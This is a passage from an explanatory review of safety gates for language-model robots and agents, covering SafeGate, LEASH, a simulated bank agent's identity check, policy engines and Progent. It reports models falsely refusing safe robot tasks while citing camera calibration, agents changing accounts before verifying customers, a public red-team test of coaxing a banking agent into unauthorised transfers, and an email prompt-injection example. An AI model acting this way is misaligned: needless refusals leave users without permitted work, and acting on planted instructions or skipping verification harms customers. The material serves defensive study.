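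In one of the researchers' examples, a robot is told to "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" but isn't told what the bottle contains. SafeGate might handle the command as follows.

1. A language model looks for hazards in the command alone, then adds a description of the rooms and objects, and finally adds what is known about the person. Each time it considers physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangers that remain after the task. It might list a spill and broken glass. It must also list what it does not know, such as the contents of the bottle and the age of the person.
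2. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template from a library written by people. A template for spills would state the conditions that prevent one, with blanks for the object and the person.
3. A program applies the rules below in order, and the first one that fits determines the decision.

| Order | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A severe hazard that nothing can prevent | Reject |
| 2 | A severe hazard that may not be preventable | Ask the user |
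| 3 | A hazard with no template | Defer until someone writes a template |
| 4 | Missing information that the model marked as critical | Ask the user |
| 5 | A critical hazard that the model is unsure about | Ask the user |
| 6 | None of the above | Authorise |

If every hazard has a template, the bottle command reaches the fourth rule, and the system asks what the bottle contains. It then repeats the analysis with the answer. The system would probably authorise the command if the bottle contains water for an adult. If it contains drain cleaner for a toddler, and the model finds that no precaution would make this safe, the system rejects the command under the first rule.

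The third rule keeps the robot from acting when it has identified a danger but has no template for controlling it. SafeGate then asks the user to supply the template, so in a home the householder would have to do the work of a safety engineer.

### Conditions during the task

Once SafeGate authorises a command, it combines the conditions from the matched templates into a "task safety contract". The examples in this table are invented.

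| Type | Requirement | Example for the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Must hold at every step | The bottle is closed |
| Guard | Must hold before a particular action | The person is awake before the robot hands over the bottle |
| Abort condition | Must never become true | A person is within half a metre of the moving robot |

A guard is a precondition, like those that robots test before each skill. The planner receives the contract along with the command. Before the robot moves, a verifier works through the plan step by step, tracking the robot, the objects, the doors and the distance to each person. If the plan violates the contract, the planner has a limited number of attempts to repair it before SafeGate rejects the command.

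During execution, a monitor checks the guards and abort conditions before each action and the invariants and abort conditions after it. Any violation halts the robot, and the planner cannot override the halt. Because the monitor checks only between actions, if the bottle came open halfway along a corridor, the robot might finish the drive before the problem was detected.

### The 230-task benchmark

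The researchers tested the decision stage on 230 commands that experts had labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, which check a robot's plans against constraints. All three ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers also gave the commands directly to GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and told them to authorise, reject or ask.

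| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands that led to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

The comparison with GPT-4o is the most informative because SafeGate uses the same model. SafeGate accepted 77 of the 83 safe commands, while GPT-4o alone accepted 43. Neither accepted any of the 100 unsafe commands. On this test, SafeGate's structure therefore reduced false blocks but could not reduce false permits, because GPT-4o alone made none. With no errors in 100 unsafe commands, the true rate of false permits could still be as high as about 3%.

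GPT-4o did not accept 40 of the safe commands, but it asked a question about each one and refused none. SafeGate asked about four safe commands and refused two. A needless question is the milder error because it takes the user a few seconds, whereas a refusal leaves the task undone.

SafeGate did much worse on the ambiguous commands, for which the right response was to ask. It asked for clarification on 13 of the 46, including the bottle command, while GPT-4o asked on 42. Obi and colleagues explain that SafeGate authorised ambiguous commands that it could resolve by reasoning, but they do not say how many of the other 33 it authorised and how many it rejected. Reasoning cannot resolve every ambiguity, such as what is in an unlabelled bottle. The headline rates exclude these commands, so a risky guess about one of them does not count as a false permit.

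The results for SELP and RoboGuard partly reflect what each was designed to do. SELP's designers assumed that the command itself is safe and concentrated on the plan. RoboGuard starts from safety rules written by a designer. A language model without access to the user's prompt applies these rules to the robot's surroundings and turns them into logical constraints, and a program then checks the plan against them. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested RoboGuard mainly against prompts designed to trick a robot into causing harm. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92.3% to under 2.5%.

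RoboGuard also comes with a proof that its output always satisfies the constraints. As with a proof about railway interlocking, this guarantee is only as good as its inputs, which here are the constraints the language model produced. Telling a robot to block an emergency exit breaks an obvious rule, while asking it to bring somebody a bottle does not, which probably explains much of the gap between RoboGuard's results on the two tests.

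SafeGate's developers created both the first version of its template library and the benchmark, so the templates may fit the benchmark's commands better than a real household's requests. SafeGate's 7.3-percentage-point lead over SELP on safe commands was not statistically significant.

The researchers also ran 30 simulated household scenarios. Ten involved a dangerous combination of harmless things, ten had missing information, and ten involved tasks that would create a danger after they were finished. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. SELP authorised all ten scenarios with missing information. But every scenario was hazardous, so a system that blocked every task it was given would also have blocked all 30.

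SafeGate authorised nothing in the simulation, so none of its safety contracts ran there. The 230-task benchmark stopped once SafeGate had decided whether to authorise each task, and the researchers describe their real-robot tests without giving success rates. There are therefore no figures for how well the contracts' invariants, guards and abort conditions work.

### Hazards the model has to notice

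SafeGate's rules are fixed, but they operate on a list that a language model wrote. If the model lists no hazards or unknowns, the first five rules do not apply and the sixth authorises the command. The Therac-25 had a similar weakness, because its software skipped a check when a counter was zero. The model also estimates how severe each hazard is and whether the robot can prevent it, so the first rule will not reject a command because of a deadly hazard that the model has rated as moderate.

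In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) measured how well nine language models recognise household hazards. They gave each model a written description of a room and asked whether one action would be safe. For example, wiping a stove burner is safe only when the burner is cold. The test had 500 safe and 500 unsafe actions. The descriptions contained all the relevant facts, so the models did not have to interpret images.

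The models recognised between 63.4% (Mistral-7B, a small model) and 99.2% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the unsafe actions. Gemini 3 Pro also classed 22.7% of the safe actions as unsafe. Qwen3-32B missed more hazards than Gemini 3 Pro but had fewer false alarms, recognising 91.8% of the unsafe actions and 93.4% of the safe ones.

The models did worse when they had to write a whole plan. Each of 243 tasks had about 12 potential hazards. To microwave a slice of potato, a robot might have to remove a metal spoon from the oven, avoid a metal plate and an expired potato, and switch everything off afterwards. Every task had at least one safe plan. Gemini 3 Pro completed 78.2% of the tasks safely, and no other model reached 65%.

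Part of the difference may arise because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of hazards. If a model handles each hazard correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will handle five in a row correctly only 77% of the time. The difference is also a reason to check each step of a finished plan separately, as SafeGate does, because a model may recognise a danger in a single action that it overlooked while planning a sequence of twenty.

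### Newer models and three gates

Zhu and colleagues tested more recent models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a real arm. Their safety system, LEASH, has three gates. The task gate checks the user's command, the action gate checks each proposed action, and the commit gate interrupts a long action to check again just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something. By then, the earlier checks may be out of date. For example, lowering a dumbbell into a laundry basket may be safe when the action begins but not after a cat has jumped in.

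Each gate sends the current camera images to a fast model that returns a safety score. The planner and the gates share a written safety policy. The figures below come from the simulation, which ran each model 276 times in each condition. Harm includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

| Model | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
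|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The gates were not responsible for all of this improvement, since the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe goals and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. The models without LEASH were not given the safety policy, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the gates from that of telling the models the rules. It also cannot show how often the action and commit gates blocked something safe, because the robot never carried out the actions they rejected.

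The task and action gates required a score above 0.5, but the commit gate surprisingly required only 0.3. Opening a gripper or pouring a liquid is often irreversible, so the loss that recovery cannot repair (*U* in the earlier formula) is high, which would normally justify a stricter gate.

On the real arm, the models' own caution led to false blocks. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and the two GPT models tested on it never moved a cleaver past a mannequin's hand or placed a knife beside it, with or without LEASH. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra had completed 30 of 36 similar runs without LEASH. The models' explanations cited the cameras and their calibration, but when the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models began the task immediately.

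### Checking every plausible state

A gate for physical movement also has to deal with measurement error. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by the founder of a company called STATE16, sets out a cautious rule. The gate permits an action only if it would be safe in every state that the robot's evidence leaves plausible. Let *U*ₜ be the set of those states at time *t*, and let *c*ₖ(*a*, *s*) be positive when action *a* in state *s* violates constraint *k*. The gate permits *a* only if

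max *c*ₖ(*a*, *s*) ≤ 0,

where the maximum covers every constraint *k* and every state *s* in *U*ₜ.

In Or's example, a warehouse robot is moving at 1.2 m/s. It takes 0.25 seconds to react, can brake at 1.6 m/s² and needs a safety margin of 0.2 m. Its stopping distance is therefore

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m.

Suppose an obstruction limits a robot's view, and its best estimate of the clearance is 1.1 m, with a possible error of 0.3 m either way. The robot can rely on only 0.8 m, which is too little for the planned movement, so the permission check should not allow it. A check that used only the best estimate would have let the robot proceed.

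SafeGate's fourth rule applies similar reasoning to commands in ordinary language. If the bottle could contain either water or drain cleaner, delivering it is not safe in every plausible state, so the system should ask. However, nobody can put a limit on what might be in a bottle the way engineers can measure the error of a distance sensor.

The rule fails if the set of plausible states leaves out the real one. At Fort Totten, nothing in the control system's readings indicated that the track might be occupied, so a worst-case check on those readings would have given the same false permit. If the set is very wide, the rule forbids almost every action, because almost every action is unsafe in some conceivable state. The rule also leaves out probability and the loss from waiting, which the earlier cost formula includes.

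In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a gate calculated where robots directed by a language model could end up, and overrode the model's proposals by withholding motion in 60.2% of control cycles. The gate therefore had a large effect on the robots' behaviour, but the figure does not show how many of the proposals were dangerous and how many were harmless and blocked unnecessarily.

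### Changing a command instead of refusing it

The system could slow the warehouse robot to about 1.04 m/s, where its stopping distance would be 0.8 m, instead of stopping it altogether. A program that does this is called a safety filter. It looks for the permitted command closest to the one it received, and leaves the command unchanged if it is already safe.

One common method, a control barrier function, limits how quickly a robot may approach danger. Let *h* be the distance remaining before the robot reaches its safety margin. A simple version limits the approach speed to *kh*, where *k* is a constant the designer chooses. With *k* at 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.6 m/s when it has 0.6 m left and up to 0.1 m/s when it has 0.1 m left. It slows smoothly and, if it follows the commands accurately, never crosses the margin.

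A filter causes fewer refusals than a gate, and it suits speeds, forces and positions because a program can calculate the closest safe value. As Or points out, the action, the state and the constraints must be in a form that the filter can evaluate. The command "Put the phone in the water" has no obvious nearest safe version. A filter could slow the arm and keep it clear of the bowl's rim, but the phone would still end up in the water.

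### Numbered permissions to move

A language model may take several seconds to answer, and by then the robot may have stopped for an obstacle. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *NAVGPT-3*, describe a navigation system that keeps late commands from taking effect. A language model plans the route, which takes it 3 to 19 seconds per decision when it navigates alone, and a smaller model issues movement commands once or twice a second. Only one operation at a time has permission to move the robot, and each permission has a version number. The process might go like this:

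1. The smaller model is driving under permission 7, and its commands all carry that number.
2. A laser sensor detects an obstacle. The system stops the robot and raises the current number to 8.
3. A movement command that was already in the queue reaches the robot with the number 7. A final filter on the robot discards it.
4. The obstacle moves away, but the robot stays where it is. The system must clear the stop, take new sensor readings and issue a new permission before the robot can move.

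Shajari's trading example used version numbers in the same way.

The researchers tested the system on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, with 30 trials per scenario in each condition. In one scenario, they sent the robot an outdated command. The full system let the planner work while the robot was moving and gave stop signals priority over everything else.

| Condition | Outdated command accepted | Stop missed | Time to halt (95th percentile) |
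|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with navigation tools | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 2.15 s |
| Planner and driver take turns, stops wait in a queue | 8 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 1.84 s |
| Planner and driver take turns, stops have priority | 3 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.42 s |
| Full system | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.18 s |

At 1 m/s, a robot would travel more than two metres in the first of these halting times and 18 cm in the last. The drop from 11 outdated commands accepted to one is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between three and one could be. The researchers did not test the system with only the version numbers removed, so they could not measure how much the numbering contributed. A robot that followed the written rule perfectly would accept no outdated commands, so the single failure suggests a flaw in how the researchers implemented the rule or recorded the events.

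### Requests that need a person's approval

An action may be physically possible and acceptably safe but still need somebody's permission, as many of an AI agent's software tool calls do. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put a separate control program between a simulated robot and the agent directing it. In a workspace shared with people, the program required human approval for actions of medium or high risk, and it blocked every request that lacked approval. Without the approval requirement, 34.2% of those requests went ahead, and the remaining checks stopped the others.

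The 100% follows almost directly from the design, since the program checked for an approval signal that the researchers generated at random. No person reviewed the requests, so the experiment did not test whether a reviewer would approve the right ones. The 34.2% is more useful because it shows that the other checks did not make the approval gate redundant, at least for the mix of requests in this simulation.

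In a wider test of 1,000 simulated trials, the program intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started and blocked no authorised ones. Qin and colleagues warn that real policies would have less clear boundaries and produce some false blocks. The program detected only 61.3% of the violations that arose after an action had begun. Without monitoring during execution, it still intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions beforehand but let every later violation continue.

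The monitor detected only 24.2% of cases where a person came too close to the robot. The researchers had set it to ignore people outside workspaces designated as shared. That designation is part of the system's state estimate and can be wrong. If someone walks into an area assumed to be unoccupied, the monitor will ignore them.

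## A bank agent that must verify identity first

A software agent can also act on a mistaken assessment of its situation, like the robot monitor that classified an occupied area as empty. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that handles customer service for a simulated bank. The agent had to verify a customer's identity before changing the account. The researchers tried several ways of enforcing this precondition and measured how often the agent changed an account too early, how many tasks it completed and how much each task cost.

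### The simulated bank

The bank comes from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 698 documents and 97 tasks, such as replacing a lost card or closing an account. A second language model plays the customer. Customers must prove their identity by correctly giving two of four details: date of birth, email address, phone number and postal address. A name or user ID is not enough. The agent looks up the customer's record, compares the details itself and then calls a tool that records the verification.

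A task succeeds only if the bank's database ends up exactly as it should, so a single wrong change makes the task fail. In the original tests, the best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks when it had to search for the documents it needed. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which ranks newer models, had a top score of 51.3% at the start of December 2026.

Lim and colleagues tested five models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones. In their main comparison, they gave the agent the documents for each task, so its success did not depend on searching for them.

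### Four designs

Suppose a caller gives a customer's name and asks the agent to change the email address on the account. The agent finds the account and tries to make the change without asking for anything else. If the change succeeds and the caller is a thief, the bank's messages will go to the thief.

The *unaided agent* has the bank's policy in its prompt, including the identity rule, and can use all its tools at every turn. If the model fails to apply the rule before changing the email address, nothing else stops the change.

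Another version adds *skill files*, three plain-language documents about the bank's procedures, the structure of a conversation and how to search for information. They include a reminder to verify customers before acting, which makes the model more likely to ask the caller for two details. If the model tries to change the address without verifying the caller, the change still goes through.

The *state machine* is a program that moves the agent through fixed phases: greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation. Requests for general information take a separate advisory route. In each phase, the program gives the model a short instruction and a limited set of tools. If the program reaches the execution phase with no record of a successful verification, it returns to the verification phase, and the agent asks the caller for identification. But if the program has the phase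 recorded as advisory or confirmation, it skips this check, and a tool call to change the address can go through.

The *tool rule* adds one check to every tool that changes data and leaves the rest of the unaided agent unchanged. If the model calls such a tool before recording a verification, the rule intercepts the call, so the email address stays the same, and the model receives an instruction to verify the customer. Once the agent has obtained two matching details and recorded the verification, the same call works.

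### The comparison on DeepSeek-v4-Pro

Lim and colleagues tested the tool rule on one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. An unauthorised change here means a call to a data-changing tool before verification succeeds. The costs cover the agent but not the simulated customer.

| Design | Tasks evaluated | Tasks with an unauthorised change | Task success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided agent | 93 | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.0091 |
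| Skill files | 93 | 5.4% | 0.484 | $0.0118 |
| State machine | 90 | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.0155 |
| Tool rule | 96 | 0% | 0.490 | $0.0224 |

With the tool rule, none of the agent's 467 calls to data-changing tools took effect before verification. This would be true of any model, because the rule blocks every such call until the agent has verified the customer's identity.

Success did not fall when the rule was added. An interruption could have confused the agent or trapped it in a loop, but the agent completed 47 of 96 tasks with the rule and 43 of 93 without it. This small difference means little, because each design attempted each task only once, and success changed from 0.484 to 0.451 when the researchers repeated the skill-file test on this model. Variation of that size can't explain the state machine's much lower result of 18 successes in 90 tasks.

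Forcing the agent to verify the customer may even help it complete some tasks. According to *SENTINEL* (2026), which generates training tasks for a bank with the same rules, the score covers the verification log as well as the bank's records. *Veritas* (2026) removed only the verification call and its result from a run of one task, and the official scorer rejected the altered run. An agent that never verifies the customer therefore fails such a task even if every other change is correct. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small fixed checks on tool calls could raise success on another benchmark by blocking changes that would have made the task impossible to complete.

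However, the tool rule could not have reduced success much in this test, because the unaided agent made an unauthorised change in only four tasks. If the agent with the rule attempted such changes about as often, the rule could have prevented at most about four successes. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been a harder test, since it made unauthorised changes in 41.7% of tasks.

The cost increase is also hard to explain. Lim and colleagues attribute it to longer conversations, and *AgentLTL* (2026) found that blocking calls with a warning added about six tool calls for the related model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But if the rule intervened in only four tasks, each would have cost an extra 32 cents, about 35 times the cost of an ordinary task. Either the rule intervened much more often than the unaided agent's record suggests, or something else differed between the runs. The study doesn't report how often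 the rule intervened. If it did so often, the unchanged success rate is stronger evidence for the rule than it first appears.

Even so, the rule costs a bank only $0.0133 per task. It prevents an unauthorised change in about 4.3% of tasks, so by the earlier cost formula it is worthwhile if such a change causes an average loss of more than 31 cents. Most callers are who they claim to be, and acting too early for a genuine customer may do no harm. If only one premature change in a thousand were made for an impostor, the rule would still be worthwhile as long as those changes caused an average loss of more than about $310 each.

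### Why the state machine failed

The state machine allowed unauthorised changes about as often as the unaided agent because its check depended on the program's estimate of the current phase. The program consulted its record of whether the customer was verified only in certain phases, so a wrong estimate could let a change through even when the record correctly showed that the customer was unverified.

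The guess could go wrong because of how the program tracked its progress. It kept a list of the customer's requests and crossed one off after each successful tool call in the execution phase. A single request often takes several calls, so the program could move on to confirmation with most of the work unfinished.

A wrong guess could also cause false blocks, because the agent might lack the tools it needed in that phase. In 6.7% of tasks, the agent made at least four failed calls in a row to the same tool, compared with 1.1% for the unaided agent. The share of data-changing calls with the right details fell from 72.2% to 53.3%. When the researchers supplied the documents, the state machine significantly reduced success on four of the five models. The state machine combined phases with restricted tools, a list of requests, and limits on retries. The researchers did not test these separately,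 so it is unclear which one hurt performance most.

The state machine sometimes made unauthorised changes more common. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, when the agent had to search for documents, the share of tasks with unauthorised changes rose from 2.1% to 9.5%.

A precondition is therefore best enforced in the tool that carries out the action. A conversation can lead to a change of email address in many ways, but they all end in a call to the same tool, so one check there covers them all. The check also leaves the model free to plan its work. Likewise, a railway signal's circuit directly tests the position of the points. This reasoning does not depend on the exact measurements, which come from one model in one simulated bank.

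A program can still track the phases of a conversation to keep an agent organised, as long as the tool makes its own check. *PolicyGuide* (2026) proposes a separate verifier that follows the agent's progress through a procedure and alerts it to missed steps.

### Written instructions

Skill files had little effect on violations where the unaided agent rarely broke the identity rule. With Haiku 4.5, they cut the share of tasks with an unauthorised change from 41.7% to 15.6%, but task success also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. The reduction in violations is far too large to be due to chance, since they disappeared from 29 tasks and appeared in only four that had none before. The fall in success is less certain, because it was the only significant change among ten comparisons of skill files with the unaided agent. When Haiku had to search for the documents, skill files cut violations from 12.5%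 to 1.0% and success stayed at 6.2%.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Researchers changed only the prompt, telling agents to stop and ask before making certain changes. For GPT-5.4, violations fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, while task success fell from 95.7% to 79.1%.

Lim and colleagues found that skill files helped most when the agent had to find its own information. Across the five models, the files turned 37 failures into successes and 22 successes into failures when the agent had to search. When it already had the right documents, they turned 36 failures into successes and 49 successes into failures. Skill files also increased the share of data-changing calls with the right details in all ten comparisons. A tool rule about identity probably would not do this, so a bank could use both.

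Instructions make a violation less likely but cannot rule it out. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in scenarios where it was at risk of violating a policy. The model made forbidden calls in over 98% of them without the policy in its prompt, and in about 13% to 15% with it.

### The effect of the simulated customer

The violation rate also depends on which model plays the customer. With GPT-4o mini as the customer, the unaided agent on Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorised changes in 32.0% of tasks, and skill files appeared to cut this to 11.3%. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the customer, the unaided rate was 10.4%, and skill files made no significant difference (11.5%). Lim and colleagues explain that GPT-4o mini, the weaker simulator, did less to move the identity check along, so more conversations reached a change without a check. They reported the larger effect in an earlier version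 of the study but withdrew it after using the same simulated customer for every model.

Haiku's high rate was more robust. It was 34.7% when another copy of Haiku played the customer and 41.7% when DeepSeek-v4-Pro did.

The chance of bad conditions, *p* in the cost formula, therefore depends on both the agent and its customers. A bank that tests an agent on simulated customers may get a poor estimate of how often the agent would act too early with real ones. A tool rule prevents these early actions however common they would be, but the bank would still need an estimate to work out how much the rule is worth.

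A low violation rate can also mean that an agent rarely gets far enough to change anything. Lim and colleagues tested three small models, which made 0.33 to 0.54 data-changing calls per task, compared with 3.50 to 5.34 for four of the larger models. In one task, Gemma-4 looked up the same customer by name 27 times and did nothing else.

### What the tool rule does not check

The tool rule checks that the agent recorded a verification, not that the customer passed one. The model compares the details itself, so if it misreads a date of birth or records a verification without asking any questions, the rule will allow its changes. Like the Therac-25's software interlocks, the rule relies partly on the component it is supposed to guard. As Lim and colleagues describe it, the rule also does not check that the verified customer owns the account the agent is about to change.

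*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger gate for voice agents at a simulated electricity company. The verification tool compares the caller's details with the company's records and refuses further attempts after three failures. Once the caller passes, the other tools work only on the verified account, so the model cannot choose a different one by mistake.

These agents can transfer an unverified caller to a human at any time. Lim and colleagues' list of data-changing tools, by contrast, includes a request for a human agent. If the tool rule covered the whole list, it could stop a genuine customer who had forgotten their details from reaching a person. The list also includes a tool that agents use both to look up accounts and to change them, so some of the 467 calls were probably look-ups. The bank's policy requires verification before look-ups too.

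Verifying the customer does not ensure that a change is correct. Meyer and colleagues found that agents respected the restriction on account access in 99.0% of calls but made the required account changes in only 54.8%. The 99.0% includes any calls in which the agent never verified the caller but did not use or reveal account information. In the bank study, the agent with the tool rule still failed 49 of 96 tasks. Shi and colleagues describe one way this can happen. An agent files a dispute about a transaction and learns that it is under review. The customer then claims all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money, and the agent pays without checking.

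*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) added fraud attempts to the same simulated bank. Some callers had stolen enough personal information to pass the identity check, while others were genuine customers whom a scammer had persuaded to send money. In a single run of 107 attacks, the four agents responded safely to between 49% and 65%. Some requests were unsafe only because of something the caller had said earlier. For example, a customer may normally transfer money between their own accounts, but the agent should refuse if the customer has admitted that the money is somebody else's payroll. The tool rule would allow the transfer because the customer's identity is not in doubt.

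## Fixed policies on what AI agents may do

The tool rule in the bank study checked one precondition, whether the agent had verified the customer. A policy engine checks each tool call against a set of written rules before the call runs. The engine runs outside the model and does not take the conversation as input, so an attacker who persuades the model does not change the engine's decision. Some systems instead have a second language model judge each call, but an attacker may be able to manipulate that model too.

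Policy engines are older than AI agents. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three general-purpose ones: Cedar, Open Policy Agent and XACML. Each engine compares a structured request with rules about the requester, the action and its target.

### A payment policy

Suppose an online shop lets an agent give refunds. Each time the agent calls a tool, the policy engine first puts the call into a standard form. Without this step, a limit on a field called "amount" could miss a refund whose size the agent had put in a field called "total". *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives the example of three versions of one email request that differ only in field order, a stray space and an empty extra field. Fatmi's program reduces all three to the same text.

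The engine then applies the shop's rules in order, and the first one that fits determines the decision.

| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool is neither "look up order" nor "refund" | Deny |
| 2 | The order belongs to someone other than the verified customer | Deny |
| 3 | The money would go anywhere except the card that paid | Deny |
| 4 | The refund is larger than the price of the order | Deny |
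| 5 | The refund is over $100 | Defer to a manager |
| 6 | None of the above | Permit |

| Call | Rule that fits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 to the card | 6 | The refund goes through |
| Refund $240 to the card | 5 | The call waits for a manager |
| Refund $40 to a bank account the customer named in the chat | 3 | The agent receives an error explaining the refusal |

The price and the card number must come from the shop's records. If the agent supplied them, it could make almost any refund fit the rules. The sample refund policy in Uchibeke (2026), *Before the Tool Call*, has this weakness in how it handles the required reason code. It checks that the code in the call is on an approved list, but not that the reason is true.

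### The Open Agent Passport test

Uchibeke's system, the Open Agent Passport, gives each agent a signed credential that lists what it may do and up to what limits. The system's engine denies a tool call if the credential is inactive or does not list that type of action, if no policy covers the action, or if the call breaks a rule. The design also lets the engine refer a call to a person, but the published program does not do this yet. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding network travel time. Most tool calls take at least 200 milliseconds, so speed is not much of an obstacle.

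Uchibeke's company tested the system by inviting the public to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The test had five levels with different policies and a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest.

| | Most permissive policy | Most restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the engine | 586 | 1,911 |
| Calls denied | 5 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

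The 74.6% measures the model, because the engine let nearly everything through. The agent made no transfer request in 202 of the attempts, and in almost all the others the attacker got the money. (Seven of the successes date from before the engine was fully connected.)

Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy in two ways, and the meaning of the zero result depends on which one applied. Under the first, the policy has "zero capabilities, $0 limit", so no transfer could ever succeed and removing the transfer tool would have worked equally well. Under the second, it permits transfers to listed recipients within set limits. The engine would then have had to separate permitted transfers from forbidden ones, but the test did not measure whether ordinary customers could still make the permitted ones. Across all five levels, the engine blocked 2,419 calls, 1,453 of them because the agent had no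 permission for that type of action.

The test is therefore good evidence that fooling the model does not get a call past the engine, at least for attackers who rely on conversation. With no successes in 879 attempts, the true success rate is probably below about one in 300. But the test does not show how often the engine blocks legitimate calls, and a policy that forbids everything would also have stopped every attack. A more informative test would use one policy that allows normal business and count both the attacks it stopped and the genuine transfers it let through. Participants also chose which level to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

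### Policies written for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A policy broad enough for every task would also permit many attacks, so a language model writes a new policy for each task and updates it as the agent learns more. In the main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The paper measures both security and task success.

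1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes a policy that also allows reading emails and posting to Slack. This adds permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes allowing posts only to that name. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
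4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the model falls for it and proposes allowing the email, the change adds a permission, and the approver can refuse it.

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks whether a policy change adds permissions. A change adds none if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. The language model can therefore propose a bad policy but cannot expand the agent's permissions without approval.

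The study's 2026 revision reports results on two benchmarks of such attacks. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task success stayed about the same on both.

These results come from simulating a careless user who approved every expansion, so requiring approval stopped nothing. The first policy provided most of the protection, cutting the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% on its own. Updates reduced it further because most of them removed permissions and only 6% needed approval. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed every expansion, but that reviewer was assumed to be alert to security and to reject malicious addresses.

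The agent in the main tests ran on GPT-4o, an older model that is easy to attack. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The tests also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent to a different but real hotel. Booking a hotel was part of the task, so a rule about tools and arguments gave no reason to block the booking.

### What a gate can guarantee

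Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state a guarantee for engines of this kind. The designer lists a finite set *A* of actions, each with parameters of fixed types, such as a recipient and a dollar amount. The model can only propose actions from this list. A function σ(*a*, parameters, context) returns "allow" or "deny", and a separate trusted program carries out the allowed actions. If σ is deterministic and contains no language model, and every action has to pass through it, then nothing the model writes can cause an action that is outside *A* or that σ denies.

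This follows almost directly from the assumptions, of which the hardest to satisfy is that every action passes through the gate. Fatmi reports that all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed in his tests. He also reports "coverage" of 99.93% in normal operation, which by his definition means that about seven attempts in 10,000 ran without a valid authorisation. He attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but faults and malformed requests will also occur in a real system.

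The guarantee limits which actions run but doesn't ensure that they serve the user. The shop's policy would allow a $40 refund even for a parcel that arrived in perfect condition. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) discusses an agent that may read and export a company's records, and a user who asks only for a summary. Exporting the records would satisfy the company's policy but go well beyond the request. The paper's system derives a temporary, narrower permission from the user's message and hides the export tool. In 306 trials with language models, no unsafe action was completed. The system still accepted unsafe drafts at rates of 9% to 27%, and eliminating them made it substantially less useful. The difficulty is working out exactly what the user's words authorise.

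*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves a limit on what any such gate can enforce. A monitor that watches a program step by step and halts it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. Formally, a rule is a safety property if every execution that breaks it reaches a point after which no continuation could repair the violation.

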